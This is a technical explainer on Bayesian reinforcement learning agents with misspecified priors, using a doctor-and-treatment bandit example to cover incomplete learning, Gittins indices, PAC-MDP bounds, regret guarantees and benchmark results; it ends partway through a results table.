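# When a Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agent Has the Wrong Prior

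## What is a Bayesian reinforcement learning agent, and in what ways can its prior be wrong?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by acting. It takes an action, receives a reward and some information, and uses both to choose its next action. A Bayesian reinforcement learning agent starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the environments it might face. It revises this distribution as data arrive and uses the revised version, called the posterior, to choose its actions.

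The designer has to supply the prior. In their survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015) count this among the main attractions of the approach, because the designer can use the prior to encode existing knowledge about the problem. But the agent then depends on that knowledge being roughly right. Murphy (2024) points out in *Reinforcement Learning* that if the agent can calculate exactly, the prior alone determines the best way for it to learn and act.

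### The agent and its environment

The environment is the process that returns an observation and a reward for each action. A policy is a rule for choosing the next action based on what has happened so far. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, which is commonly defined in one of two ways. The agent can add up rewards over a fixed number of steps, called the horizon. Alternatively, it can add up all future rewards after multiplying a reward *t* steps away by γ to the power *t*, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of a reward now. The choice of definition affects learning because trying something unfamiliar usually reduces early reward and increases later reward.

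Most of the theory concerns Markov decision processes, in which the probabilities of the environment's next state depend only on its current state and the agent's action. The simplest case has a single state and is called a multi-armed bandit, after slot machines. Each action is an "arm" with its own distribution of rewards.

A small example illustrates most of the ideas. A doctor treats patients one after another and has two treatments. The doctor knows that the old one works for 55% of patients. The new one works with a probability *p* unknown to the doctor. A recovery is worth 1 and a failure 0.

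### Updating a belief by counting

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the data, then rescales so that everything sums to one. For a success probability the arithmetic is very easy if the prior is a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

p^(α−1) · (1−p)^(β−1)

A success multiplies this density by *p* and a failure multiplies it by 1−*p*. So the posterior is again a Beta distribution, with α one higher after a success and β one higher after a failure.

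Suppose the doctor starts with Beta(1, 1), the uniform prior, which treats all values of *p* alike. If three of the first four patients on the new treatment recover, the posterior is Beta(4, 2). Its mean is α/(α+β) = 4/6, or about 0.67, which is also the probability the doctor should assign to the next patient recovering.

The observed success rate was 3/4, so the prior has pulled the estimate towards its mean of 1/2. A Beta prior is equivalent to data from α+β imaginary patients, two in this case, which the doctor pools with data from the four real ones. A sceptical doctor who starts from Beta(1, 2), with a mean of 1/3, ends at 4/7, or 0.57. A doctor with the prior Beta(10, 20) also starts at 1/3 but ends at only 13/34, or 0.38. A prior can therefore be wrong in its strength as well as in its mean.

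The same holds for rewards that follow a normal distribution. *Bayesian Online Model Selection* (2026) writes the posterior mean as a weighted average of the prior mean and the sample mean. If rewards have unit variance, a prior with variance σ² carries the weight of 1/σ² observations. A prior with variance 0.01 therefore counts as much as 100 observations, and the prior mean has more weight than the sample mean until the agent has that many.

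In environments with several states, the agent needs the Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes. For each state and action, the agent keeps a count for every possible next state and adds one to the matching count after each transition. The predicted probability of a next state is its count divided by the total count for that state and action.

This is convenient, but it can hide a bad assumption. In most problems an action leads to only a few states, and *Model-Based Bayesian Exploration* (2013) notes that an agent with a Dirichlet prior can need many examples to learn that the rest are very unlikely. If there are 1,000 states with a starting count of one each, and 100 transitions all lead to the same state, the agent still gives that state a probability of only 101/1,100, about 9%.

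### Planning with the belief as part of the state

What should the doctor do first? Suppose that two patients remain and that the prior is uniform. Giving both the old treatment yields 1.10 recoveries on average. The new treatment yields only 0.5 on the first patient, but it also teaches something. After a recovery its mean rises to 2/3 and the doctor uses it again. After a failure its mean falls to 1/3 and the doctor goes back to the old treatment. The expected total is

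0.5 + 0.5 × 0.667 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 1.108

which is slightly more than 1.10. The doctor should begin with the treatment that looks worse. With a single patient left there would be no later use for the information, and the old treatment would be the right choice.

The general method is to treat the agent's belief as part of the state. This gives a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. Its states are pairs (*s*, *b*), where *s* is the state of the environment and *b* is the current belief, for instance the table of Dirichlet counts. The value *V* of such a pair is the best expected total reward from there on, and it satisfies a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of one state through the values of its successors:

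V(s, b) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ · Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, b, a) · V(s′, b′) ]

Here R(s, a) is the immediate reward, which is assumed to be known. P(s′ | s, b, a) is the probability of the next state, averaged over all the environments the agent considers possible and weighted by *b*. *b*′ is the agent's belief after it sees the move to *s*′. The sum runs over next states only, because the transition fully determines *b*′, as Kolter and Ng (2009) explain in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*. Because *b*′ appears on the right-hand side, the value of an action includes the benefit of what the agent will learn from it. The Bayes-optimal policy takes the maximising action for every state and belief.

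The prior enters this equation in two ways. It is the starting value of *b*, and the agent also uses it to predict future data and so to judge whether they are worth collecting. For example, the sceptical doctor with a Beta(1, 2) prior and two patients left never tries the new treatment, because even a recovery would raise its mean only to 1/2, below 0.55. In such cases a wrong prior can go uncorrected permanently, because the agent never collects the data that might correct it.

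Solving the equation exactly is rarely possible. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues note that the number of reachable pairs can grow as the number of states raised to the power of the number of steps. With five states and ten steps, that is almost ten million pairs.

Thompson sampling is an alternative that takes much less computation. The agent draws one environment at random from its posterior, acts optimally for that environment, updates, and draws again. In a bandit it draws at every step, while in problems with several states it usually keeps one draw for a whole episode. It doesn't plan to gain information, and explores only because its draws vary while the posterior is still wide. Under the uniform prior, the doctor would draw a *p* above 0.55, and so choose the new treatment, with probability 0.45. After three recoveries in four patients, that probability rises to about 0.74, whereas the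 Bayes-optimal policy would by then choose the new treatment with certainty. Thompson sampling also needs a good prior. According to *Priors Matter* (2025), the agent explores too much if its posterior narrows too slowly and too little if it narrows too fast.

*Learning the Distribution with Largest Mean* (Kaufmann and Garivier, 2017) traces bandit models to Thompson's 1933 work on medical trials. Robbins introduced regret in 1952, and in 1956 Bellman showed that dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step, solves the Bayesian bandit in principle. In control engineering, Feldbaum's 1961 work on "dual control" dealt with the same problem, where a controller has to learn a system's parameters while steering it.

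### Two kinds of regret, and a distance between priors

Regret is the reward that a policy loses by comparison with the best policy for the environment, the one an agent would follow if it knew the environment from the start. There are two versions of it. Fixed-environment regret, also known as frequentist regret, takes one environment as given and averages only over chance outcomes and the agent's own random choices. In a bandit whose best arm has mean μ*, over *T* steps, it is

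T · μ* − (expected total reward of the policy)

Bayesian regret averages this quantity again, over environments drawn from a prior. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues stress that the choice of measure is separate from the choice of algorithm, so one can judge a Bayesian agent by either measure.

The regrets below are in expected recoveries, for the doctor with two patients left. "Try the new one" means giving the first patient the new treatment, and giving it to the second only if the first recovers.

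| Policy | p = 0.7 | p = 0.3 | Average, p uniform | Average, p from Beta(1, 2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Try the new one | 0.045 | 0.325 | 0.194 | 0.294 |
| Old treatment twice | 0.300 | 0 | 0.203 | 0.061 |

Trying the new treatment is Bayes-optimal under the uniform prior, and it has the lower average regret in the third column. The best achievable reward in each environment does not depend on the agent's policy, so maximising expected reward under a prior is always the same as minimising Bayesian regret under that prior. A Bayes-optimal policy can still have higher regret than another policy in a particular environment, as in the column for *p* = 0.3, or on average under a different prior, as in the last column.

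Theorists often measure how far apart two priors are by their total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. This distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that share no possible outcomes. The uniform prior and Beta(1, 2) differ most on the event that *p* is below one half, which has probability 1/2 under the uniform prior and 3/4 under Beta(1, 2), so the distance between them is 1/4.

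### Three ways for a prior to be wrong

Sometimes tasks really do come from a distribution. *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a news website that can recommend only a few articles to each new user before the user leaves. Users' tastes follow some distribution *P*, but the website's algorithm uses a prior *P*′. The prior is wrong to the extent that *P*′ differs from *P*, which one could in principle measure with data from enough users. Bayesian regret under *P* is the natural measure of performance here. The last column of the table describes another such case, in which new treatments come from Beta(1, 2) but the doctor assumes a uniform distribution.

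In other problems there is only one environment. The new treatment has one success rate, and there may be no population of treatments that it came from, and so no true distribution for the prior to match. The prior can still put very little weight on the truth. If *p* is 0.7, Beta(10, 20) is a poor prior for the doctor to start with, because it puts well under 1% of its weight on values above 0.6. (A continuous prior gives every exact value probability zero, so the weight near the truth is what matters.) Authors often require only that the prior contain a "grain of truth", which means some positive weight, however small, on the true environment. Performance in the one-environment case is measured by fixed-environment regret. Both this case and that of the news website are called prior misspecification.

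Worse, the prior may exclude the true environment altogether, which is called model misspecification. In *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, Dai, Chen and Qian (2026) call a family of reward models misspecified if no single member gives the true distribution of rewards for every action. For example, a family of two models is misspecified if one is right only about the old treatment and the other only about the new treatment, even though each treatment has a model that describes it correctly.

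In the medical example, every Beta prior assumes that *p* stays constant. If a microbe slowly becomes resistant to the drug, *p* changes, so every Beta prior gives the true environment zero weight. Bayes' rule cannot correct this, because it multiplies prior weights, and a weight of zero stays at zero whatever the data. One response is to use a universal prior, which gives some weight to every computable environment.

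The distinction between the two kinds of misspecification is less sharp in practice than in theory. A prior that gives the true environment a weight of one in a trillion formally contains a grain of truth, but over a horizon of fifty steps that weight may help the agent no more than a weight of zero.

### If the prior is only a belief

On one view of probability, a prior is a statement of what someone believes, so there is nothing in the world for it to match, and much of the talk about wrong priors looks confused. On this view, an agent that updates by Bayes' rule and maximises expected reward has made no error. The technical literature often uses language that fits this view. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2012), for example, describes the agent as acting optimally "with respect to its beliefs". This means that the agent's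 actions are consistent with its beliefs, but it leaves open how much reward the agent will actually collect.

Someone who holds this view can still call a prior wrong in more than one sense. For one, the distribution in the computer may not match what the designer believes. Few people who use a Dirichlet prior with equal counts think that all 1,000 states are equally likely to come next. They choose it because it is easy to update. Simchowitz and colleagues go further and treat any prior chosen in practice as an approximation at best.

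A second person can also judge the agent using different beliefs or better information. For example, a regulator who doubts a company's optimism about its drug can ask how the company's policy would do if *p* were 0.3. The policy that was optimal under the uniform prior would then lose 0.325 recoveries over two patients, whichever interpretation of probability one accepts.

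## Why does experience sometimes fail to correct a wrong prior?

Suppose that the new treatment works for 70% of patients, and that the doctor starts with the pessimistic prior Beta(10, 20). If colleagues publish their results with the new treatment, the doctor can update this prior by counting recoveries and failures. After *n* reported patients, 70% of whom recovered, the posterior mean is (10 + 0.7*n*)/(30 + *n*). It passes the old treatment's 0.55 at the 44th patient, so 44 cases are enough for the doctor to favor the new treatment despite a badly wrong prior.

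A doctor who can learn only from their own patients may, like the sceptical doctor with two patients left, never try the new treatment. The posterior then stays at Beta(10, 20).

Unlike a passive observer's beliefs, an agent's beliefs determine which data it receives. Economists call it incomplete learning when an agent settles permanently on one action without finding out that another is better.

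### An example with a single try

The simplest case has no noise. A known arm gives a reward of 0.5 every round. An unknown arm gives 1 every round if it is good and 0 every round if it is bad, so one try reveals which it is. The agent's prior probability that the arm is good is *p* (in this example *p* is a belief, not a success rate). The discount factor is 0.9, so a constant reward of *r* per round is worth *r*/(1 − 0.9) = 10*r* in total.

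An agent that never tries the unknown arm collects 5. An agent that tries it and finds it good stays with it and collects 10. If the arm is bad, the agent gets nothing in the first round and then returns to the known arm, which is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The expected total from trying is therefore

10p + 4.5(1 − p) = 4.5 + 5.5p

This exceeds 5 only if *p* is greater than 0.5/5.5 = 1/11, or about 0.091.

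With *p* = 0.10, trying the unknown arm is worth 5.05, compared with 5 for staying with the known arm, so the Bayes-optimal agent tries it in the first round and learns whether it is good. With *p* = 0.09, trying is worth only 4.995, so the agent chooses the known arm. Nothing it then observes changes *p*, and it keeps choosing the known arm in every later round. If the unknown arm is good, this agent collects 5 instead of 10, although its prior was only one percentage point lower.

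Thompson sampling, by contrast, eventually tries the arm with probability one at *p* = 0.09. In each round it has a 0.09 probability of drawing "good" and trying the arm. Its posterior doesn't change until that first try, which takes about 1/0.09 ≈ 11 rounds on average. The table gives the expected discounted reward of each policy.

| Policy | Arm is good | Arm is bad | Average at p = 0.09 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
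| Never try (Bayes-optimal) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Try at once | 10 | 4.5 | 4.995 |
| Thompson sampling | 7.49 | 4.75 | 4.998 |

The three policies are almost equally good under the agent's prior, so a tiny difference in the last column determines whether the value in the first column is 5 or 10.

Whether never trying is a mistake depends on where the agent's prior of 0.09 came from. If 9 in every 100 such arms are good, then over 100 arms an agent that never tries misses 9 × 5 = 45, while an agent that always tries loses 91 × 0.5 = 45.5, so never trying is slightly better. But if there is only one arm, and the designer picked 0.09 because it seemed suitably cautious, the missing 5 is a real loss and the agent cannot discover it.

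The threshold also depends on how much the agent expects to lose if the unknown arm is bad. If trying the unknown arm when it is bad also destroyed the known arm, trying it would be worth 10*p*, and the agent would need *p* above 1/2. Dogmatic priors, discussed under universal priors, discourage exploration by making the agent expect this kind of loss.

### The Gittins index

For arms with noisy rewards, a similar comparison gives the Gittins index. Suppose the agent can play an arm for as long as it likes and then switch permanently to a fixed payment per round. The index is the payment that makes the agent indifferent between playing the arm first and taking the payment immediately. *The Learning Component of Dynamic Allocation Indices* (Gittins and Wang, 1992) divides the index into the expected immediate reward and an upward adjustment for uncertainty that playing the arm could resolve.

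In the example above, the index of the unknown arm is *p*/(1 − 0.9(1 − *p*)). At *p* = 0.09 this is 0.497, of which 0.09 is expected reward and 0.407 is the value of learning. Even with this large bonus for information, the index is just below the known arm's 0.5.

Gittins and Jones proved in the 1970s that playing the arm with the highest index is Bayes-optimal if the agent discounts each round by the same factor and results from one arm carry no information about the others. This splits one large problem into a small one for each arm. Because an arm's index depends only on that arm's own results, an abandoned arm keeps the index it had when the agent left it. The agent returns to that arm, and resumes learning about it, only if the replacement's index falls below that level.

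A doctor with a uniform prior over the new treatment's success rate has an endless line of patients and a discount factor of 0.9. The new treatment starts with an index of about 0.70, well above the old treatment's 0.55, so the doctor tries it. A single failure changes the posterior to Beta(1, 2) and lowers the index to about 0.50. The doctor already knows the old treatment's success rate, so its index stays at 0.55 and the doctor never uses the new treatment again. If the new treatment works for 70% of patients, three doctors in ten abandon it after their first patient. Another 6% abandon it after one recovery followed by two failures. So over a third of doctors permanently reject the better treatment, even though they initially considered all success rates equally likely.

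### How general the problem is

Rothschild (1974) brought this problem into economics in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*. His seller can charge one of a finite number of prices, each of which is an arm, and doesn't know how likely customers are to buy at each one. Rothschild proved that a seller who discounts future profits and follows the Bayes-optimal policy can, with positive probability, settle permanently on the wrong price. In *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, Brezzi and Lai (2000) extended the result to discounted bandits more generally, for an agent that follows the Gittins index. As in the doctor's case, there is always some chance that a run of early bad luck will push the best arm's index below a level that another arm's index then stays above.

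Bandits are a special case because each action brings information only about itself. Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, allowed much more general sets of actions, again with an infinite horizon and discounting. They proved that under general conditions the agent's beliefs converge, but the limit may not be concentrated on the truth. Complete learning is optimal in only some of their cases.

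The agent's belief has to converge because it is bounded and because, under Bayes' rule, today's belief equals the average of tomorrow's possible beliefs, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is. In the one-try example, a try moves the belief to 1 with probability *p* and to 0 with probability 1 − *p*, which averages to the current belief, *p*. The belief can converge either because the agent has found the truth or because the agent's actions have stopped producing data that could change it.

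Experience can fail to correct a wrong prior even without noise, as the one-try example suggests. Aghion, Bolton and colleagues (1991), in *Optimal Learning by Experimentation*, first studied an agent with deterministic payoffs, then added noise. They found that local properties of the payoff function, such as its smoothness, are crucial to whether the agent ends up with the highest payoff. Smoothness could matter because the agent can try a slightly different action near a smooth peak, and see whether payoffs rise in that direction, while losing very little reward. An agent with two separate arms can't make such a small change and must give up a whole round's reward to learn anything.

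### Actions that teach nothing

McLennan showed in 1984 that a seller can stay in the trap even when it can choose any price and make small experiments. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) gives an example. A customer buys with probability either 1.4 − 0.9 × price or 0.8 − 0.3 × price, and the seller doesn't know which formula is right. Both formulas give 0.5 at a price of 1, so a sale at that price doesn't change the seller's belief.

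The best price is 0.78 under the first formula and 1.33 under the second. A seller who gives the second formula a probability of 2/3 and maximises revenue from the next customer alone charges exactly 1. The belief then stays at 2/3 and the price stays at 1 for every later customer. This costs the seller about 8% of the attainable revenue if the first formula is right and 6% if the second is.

It may seem unlikely that anyone would start at exactly 2/3. But Harrison and colleagues proved that in the linear case the seller's belief can approach this value and can never cross it. Suppose the seller starts at 1/2. If the second formula is right, the belief always ends at 2/3, so the seller never finds out. If the first is right, let *Q* be the probability of ending at 2/3 instead of at the correct belief of 0. The final beliefs must average to the starting belief, so

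1/2 = 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 × Q

which gives *Q* = 1/2. Overall, three such sellers in four never learn which formula is right. The loss grows in proportion to the number of customers. In simulations from this starting point, it reached the ideal profit from about 27 customers after 500 had come.

This seller is short-sighted, but agents that count the value of information can get stuck too. *Some People Never Learn, Rationally* (Loertscher and McLennan, 2020) proves that if a short-sighted agent can get stuck in this way, then under certain smoothness conditions a Bayes-optimal agent can too, as long as its discount factor is small enough. The paper attributes this to a "stochastic ratchet effect". Near the critical belief, the agent's actions are nearly uninformative, so its belief moves in steps proportional to its distance from that point. Suppose each observation either halves the distance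 or increases it by half. After one of each, the distance is 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 of what it was. The belief therefore tends to drift towards the critical belief, and learning slows down as it does so.

Experience can also fail to correct an agent that uses a single best estimate instead of a full posterior. A certainty-equivalent rule estimates the unknown quantity, acts as if the estimate were exact, and repeats. *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control* (Keskin and Zeevi, 2017) studies a system whose response is an unknown number θ times the agent's control setting, plus noise. In its example, θ is 2.5 and the rule sets the control to the current estimate minus 1. If the estimate comes close to 1, the control comes close to 0, and the response is almost pure noise. In 20% of 2,000 simulated runs, the estimate settled at 1 and was still there after 30,000 rounds. The paper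 also proves that a wide class of such rules get stuck in this way with positive probability.

Keskin and Zeevi's agent uses least squares and has no explicit prior. But when the noise is normally distributed, its estimate equals the posterior mean under a flat prior, so a Bayesian agent that acts only on its posterior mean has the same weakness.

### What prevents it

A more patient agent is willing to try at a lower *p*. In the one-try example with discount factor γ, the threshold is (1 − γ)/(2 − γ), which falls from 1/3 at γ = 0.5 to 1/11 at 0.9 and 1/101 at 0.99. With no discounting and a horizon of *T* rounds, the setting of many regret guarantees, the threshold is 1/(*T* + 1), so a horizon of ten rounds also gives 1/11. But for any fixed γ below 1, a low enough *p* still stops the agent from trying. Patience does more for the seller who can choose any price. Loertscher and McLennan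 point out that an agent with a discount factor close to 1 generally avoids nearly uninformative actions. In the linear pricing example, the seller's price jumps from one side of the uninformative price to the other as its belief changes.

A second safeguard is to make every action the agent takes informative. Harrison and colleagues proved that a seller's belief approaches the truth exponentially fast if the two formulas differ by at least some minimum amount at every price charged. Even the short-sighted seller's total loss then stays below a fixed bound, however many customers come. In their simulations, a seller who kept prices at least 0.2 away from 1 had a total loss equal to the ideal profit from about 7 customers, whether 1,000 or 10,000 came. With a margin of 0.05, the loss rose to the ideal profit from about 40 customers.

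Prior knowledge can sometimes keep the agent from getting stuck. Keskin and Zeevi proved that their rule always finds the true value if the range of values it considers possible excludes the uninformative estimate. In their example, an agent that knew in advance that θ was at least 1.5 could not get stuck at 1. A narrower range is therefore safer here than a wider one, provided it still contains the true value.

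Changes in the environment help less reliably. When Keskin and Zeevi let θ rise and fall slowly within a bounded range, about 20% of runs again settled at 1. The problem disappeared only when θ moved away from the uninformative value faster than a critical rate.

Finally, data may arrive regardless of what the agent does, as with the colleagues' published results. The agent's beliefs then no longer affect what data it sees, and enough data will correct any prior that gives the truth some weight, provided the truth predicts different data from the alternatives. But the correction may come too late to add much reward. Suppose the agent with *p* = 0.09 has a 1% chance at the start of each round of seeing someone else try the unknown arm. It will learn the truth after about 100 rounds on average. With a discount factor of 0.9, its expected total reward if the arm is good rises only from 5 to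 about 5.5, out of a possible 10.

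## How well does a Bayes-optimal agent do in one fixed environment?

More than a third of doctors who follow the Bayes-optimal policy with a uniform prior and a discount factor of 0.9 permanently reject a new treatment that works for 70% of patients. Researchers judge such a policy in the agent's actual environment by using fixed-environment regret or a standard called PAC-MDP ("probably approximately correct" in Markov decision processes).

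### The PAC-MDP standard

Let V*(s) be the highest expected reward that any policy can earn over the next *H* steps from state *s* in the true environment, and let V(s) be what the agent's policy will earn. An algorithm is PAC-MDP if, in every environment and with probability at least 1 − δ,

V(s) ≥ V*(s) − ε

on all but a limited number of steps. The limit must be a polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions, *H*, 1/ε and 1/δ. The bad steps can come at any time, so an agent may act well for a long while and then act badly again.

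Algorithms usually meet this standard through optimism. The agent assumes that any action it has rarely tried in a state is very valuable, so it tries that action until it has a good estimate of its value. One such algorithm adds a bonus of β/√*n* to the reward of an action tried *n* times, where β is a constant. The bonus shrinks at the same rate as the standard error of an average. For a treatment that works for 75% of patients, the standard error of the observed success rate is 0.043 after 100 patients and 0.0043 after 10,000.

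### A smaller bonus that imitates the Bayesian

Kolter and Ng wanted to approximate the Bayes-optimal policy without solving the Bellman equation over all future beliefs. Their algorithm plans with the average transition probabilities under its current belief, treats that belief as fixed, and adds a bonus of β/(1 + *n*), where *n* counts observations, including the imaginary ones contributed by the prior.

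This bonus shrinks much faster than β/√*n* because it depends on how much one more observation can change the agent's belief. After 100 patients, the next result moves the doctor's estimate by at most about 0.01, and after 10,000 by at most about 0.0001. A Bayesian who plans only *H* steps ahead gains little from such small changes, even while the estimate is still off by much more.

Their first theorem sets β to 2*H*² and stops updating the belief about an action once its count passes 4*H*³/ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm is then within ε of the Bayes-optimal policy on all but

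O( |S| |A| H⁶ / ε² · log(|S| |A| / δ) )

steps, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The proof first shows that the bonus covers everything a Bayesian could gain by learning during the next *H* steps, so the algorithm never undervalues an action by comparison with the Bayesian. It then considers two cases. If the agent is likely to reach a rarely tried action soon, counts rise, and this can happen only a limited number of times. If it is unlikely to, the remaining bonuses are too small to matter and its policy is nearly Bayes-optimal.

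The corresponding PAC-MDP bound at the time grew as |S|²|A|H⁶/ε³. For five states, two actions, *H* = 6 and ε = 0.5, the two expressions come to about 1.9 million and 19 million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. Kolter and Ng's experiment on a problem of this size ran for 5,000 steps, so we can't learn much about it from either bound.

The smaller bound also gives a different guarantee, because it concerns the Bayes-optimal value. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Bounded Optimal Exploration in MDP*, points out that this value is the reward the agent believes it will get, which can differ from the reward it gets. The sceptical doctor with two patients left, who never tries the new treatment, matches the Bayes-optimal policy on every step. If the new treatment works for 70% of patients, this doctor still loses an average of 0.15 recoveries per patient by not using it.

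### Why a fast-shrinking bonus can fail permanently

Kolter and Ng's second theorem covers any algorithm whose bonus is at most β/*n*^*k*, where β is constant and *k* is greater than 1/2. For each such algorithm there is an environment in which, with probability above 0.15, the agent falls short of the optimum by more than a fixed amount on an unbounded number of steps. Their own algorithm has *k* = 1, so it is not PAC-MDP.

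The proof needs only two arms. One pays 1 with probability 3/4, but the agent doesn't know this probability. The other has a known payoff slightly below 3/4. However large *n* is, the unknown arm's average after *n* pulls has a probability of about 0.16 of being at least one standard error below 3/4. The standard error shrinks as 1/√*n* and the bonus shrinks faster, so beyond some *n* the bonus is less than half a standard error. An average that low plus the bonus is then below 3/4 by more than the size of the bonus. If the known payoff is between that sum and 3/4, the agent switches to the known arm. It never returns, because pulling the known arm teaches it nothing about the other.

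Suppose that β = 1 and the bonus is 1/*n*. The new treatment works for 75% of patients and the old one is known to work for 71%. If only 14 of the first 22 patients on the new treatment recover, its score is 14/22 + 1/22 = 0.68, which is below 0.71, so the doctor abandons it. The probability of 14 or fewer recoveries is 16%. Some doctors give up sooner (two failures at the start are enough), so the total probability of abandoning the new treatment is higher. A doctor who abandons it loses an average of 0.04 recoveries per patient from then on.

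A larger β makes the loss smaller. In this proof the gap between the arms is about 3/(64β), which is 0.047 for β = 1 and 0.0007 for β = 72, the value that the first theorem requires when *H* = 6. Kolter and Ng describe the setting as fairly extreme and say that even then there is relatively little suboptimality.

### From bonuses to exact Bayesian behaviour

An exact Bayesian agent adds no bonus, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. But Kolter and Ng conclude that the Bayes-optimal policy is not PAC-MDP either, and one can derive this from their first proof. With β = 2*H*², the value computed with the bonus is never below the exact Bayesian value. Once the agent with the bonus has stopped trying the new treatment, it values the next *H* patients at *H* times the old treatment's success rate. The exact Bayesian value cannot be higher, and the old treatment alone already achieves it,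 so an exact Bayesian agent with the same results has no reason to try the new treatment either. The prior shifts its estimate only by order 1/*n*, which a somewhat larger β covers.

This argument assumes that the agent looks the same number of steps ahead, *H*, at every step. It also allows the environment to depend on *H*. The further ahead the agent plans, the closer together the two arms must be for the proof to work.

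### A long, fixed horizon

The results are much better for an agent that knows it will act for exactly *n* rounds and values them all equally. Lattimore (2015), in *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits*, studied this case for normally distributed rewards with variance 1. The finite-horizon version of the Gittins index depends on the number of rounds left, *m*, instead of a discount factor. Lattimore proved that it equals

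posterior mean + σ · √(2 log B)

where σ is the posterior standard deviation and *B* is at most *m*/(log *m*)^(3/2). Up to a constant factor, *B* is also at least the smaller of this quantity and *m*σ²/√log(*m*σ²). With a flat prior, σ is one over the square root of the number of times the agent has tried the arm. As long as many rounds remain, the bonus therefore shrinks at about the slow rate that optimistic algorithms use.

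The agent's exploration bonus shrinks as it has less time left to use what it learns. For an arm tried 100 times, the standard error is 0.1, and Lattimore's numerical approximation gives a bonus of about 0.22 with 9,900 rounds left, 0.10 with 1,000 left and zero with 10 left.

For the flat prior, Lattimore proved that the fixed-environment regret of this strategy is at most a constant times

Σ ( log(n)/Δᵢ + Δᵢ )

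where Δᵢ is the amount by which arm *i* falls short of the best arm, and the sum covers every arm that does fall short. No strategy that does reasonably well in all environments can improve on the logarithmic growth. The finite-horizon index strategy is not exactly Bayes-optimal, because Gittins's theorem requires discounting. With two arms, however, Lattimore showed that the fully Bayesian strategy has the same guarantee.

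The proof is hardest at the end of the horizon, where the index falls towards the plain average and no longer compensates for earlier bad luck. Lattimore shows that the strategy tries near-optimal arms often enough in the first half of the horizon to make their averages reliable in the second half.

The two results are compatible because the agents plan over different horizons. If an agent with two arms and horizon *n* permanently abandons the better arm during the first half, it loses at least Δ*n*/2. Its total expected regret grows only as log(*n*)/Δ, so the probability of this mistake is at most of order log(*n*)/(Δ²*n*), which goes to zero as *n* grows. For an agent that always looks *H* steps ahead, the probability stays above 0.15 in Kolter and Ng's environment, however long the agent runs.

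Lattimore also proved that regret eventually grows logarithmically under any Gaussian prior with positive variance, but this can take a very long time. For example, if an arm has a prior variance of 0.01 and a prior mean 1 below that of the other arm, its bonus is at most √(0.02 log *m*). If the other arm performs as expected, the agent does not try this one unless log *m* is at least 50, which requires a horizon of more than 10²¹ rounds.

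An agent can also use a Bayesian posterior without following the Bayes-optimal policy. *On Bayesian index policies for sequential resource allocation* (Kaufmann, 2016) studies an agent that scores each arm by a high quantile of its posterior and raises that quantile towards 100% as rounds pass. For a broad class of reward distributions, a slight variant of this rule achieves the lowest possible asymptotic regret in every fixed environment. The prior only needs to have positive density over all possible means, provided the agent tries each arm once at the start and knows bounds that keep the means away from the extremes.

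### What a grain of truth guarantees

A simple argument gives a guarantee for a finite horizon and any kind of prior. Suppose the prior gives probability *p* to the true environment, and the policy's Bayesian regret is *R*. This is an average over environments, so

R = p × (regret in the true environment) + (1 − p) × (average regret in the others)

Regret is never negative, so the first term is at most *R*, and the regret in the true environment is at most *R*/*p*.

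To use this, we need a bound on *R*. *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling* (Bubeck and Liu, 2013) proves that with *K* arms, rewards between 0 and 1, and any prior, Thompson sampling has a Bayesian regret of at most 14√(*nK*) after *n* rounds. The Bayes-optimal policy minimises Bayesian regret, so the bound also applies to it. Only the constant can be improved, because under some priors every algorithm has a Bayesian regret of at least √(*nK*)/20.

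In an environment with prior probability *p*, the regret of the Bayes-optimal policy is therefore at most 14√(*nK*)/*p*. This bound grows more slowly than *n*, so the average regret per round goes to zero as the horizon grows. But rewards lie between 0 and 1, so regret can never exceed *n*, and with two arms the bound is below *n* only after 392/*p*² rounds. That is about 4 million rounds for *p* = 0.01 and about 4 × 10²⁶ for *p* = 10⁻¹².

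In general, no argument can avoid dividing by *p*. In the one-try example with ten undiscounted rounds, an agent with *p* = 0.09 never tries the unknown arm. It loses 5 if the arm is good and nothing if it is bad, so its Bayesian regret is 0.45. Dividing by 0.09 gives 5, which is exactly the loss in the good environment.

With a continuous prior, the same argument applies to a set of environments. The doctor with the prior Beta(10, 20) assigns less than 1% probability to success rates above 0.6, so the bound on average regret over those rates is uninformative for at least the first 4 million patients.

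### Experiments with deliberately wrong priors

In *Benchmarking for Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, Castronovo, Ernst and colleagues (2015) compared algorithms on environments drawn at random from a known distribution. In the accurate condition, each algorithm had that distribution as its prior. In the inaccurate condition, each had a Dirichlet prior with a count of one for every possible next state. The score is the discounted reward averaged over many environments, so the inaccurate condition measures average performance under the wrong prior, not performance in any one environment.

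One problem is a 5 × 5 grid, where the agent earns 10 for getting from one corner to the opposite one and each move has an unknown chance of failing. Another is a chain of five states with the best rewards at the far end. The table gives each algorithm's score with the best of the settings tested.

| Algorithm | Grid, accurate | Grid, inaccurate | Chain, accurate | Chain, inaccurate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
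| Random actions | 0.22 | 0.23 | 31.1 | 31.7 |
| Greedy, with some random actions | 6.90 | 0.63 | 40.6 | 37.7 |
| Kolter and Ng's bonus | 6.76 | 0.29 | 41.7 | 38.3 |
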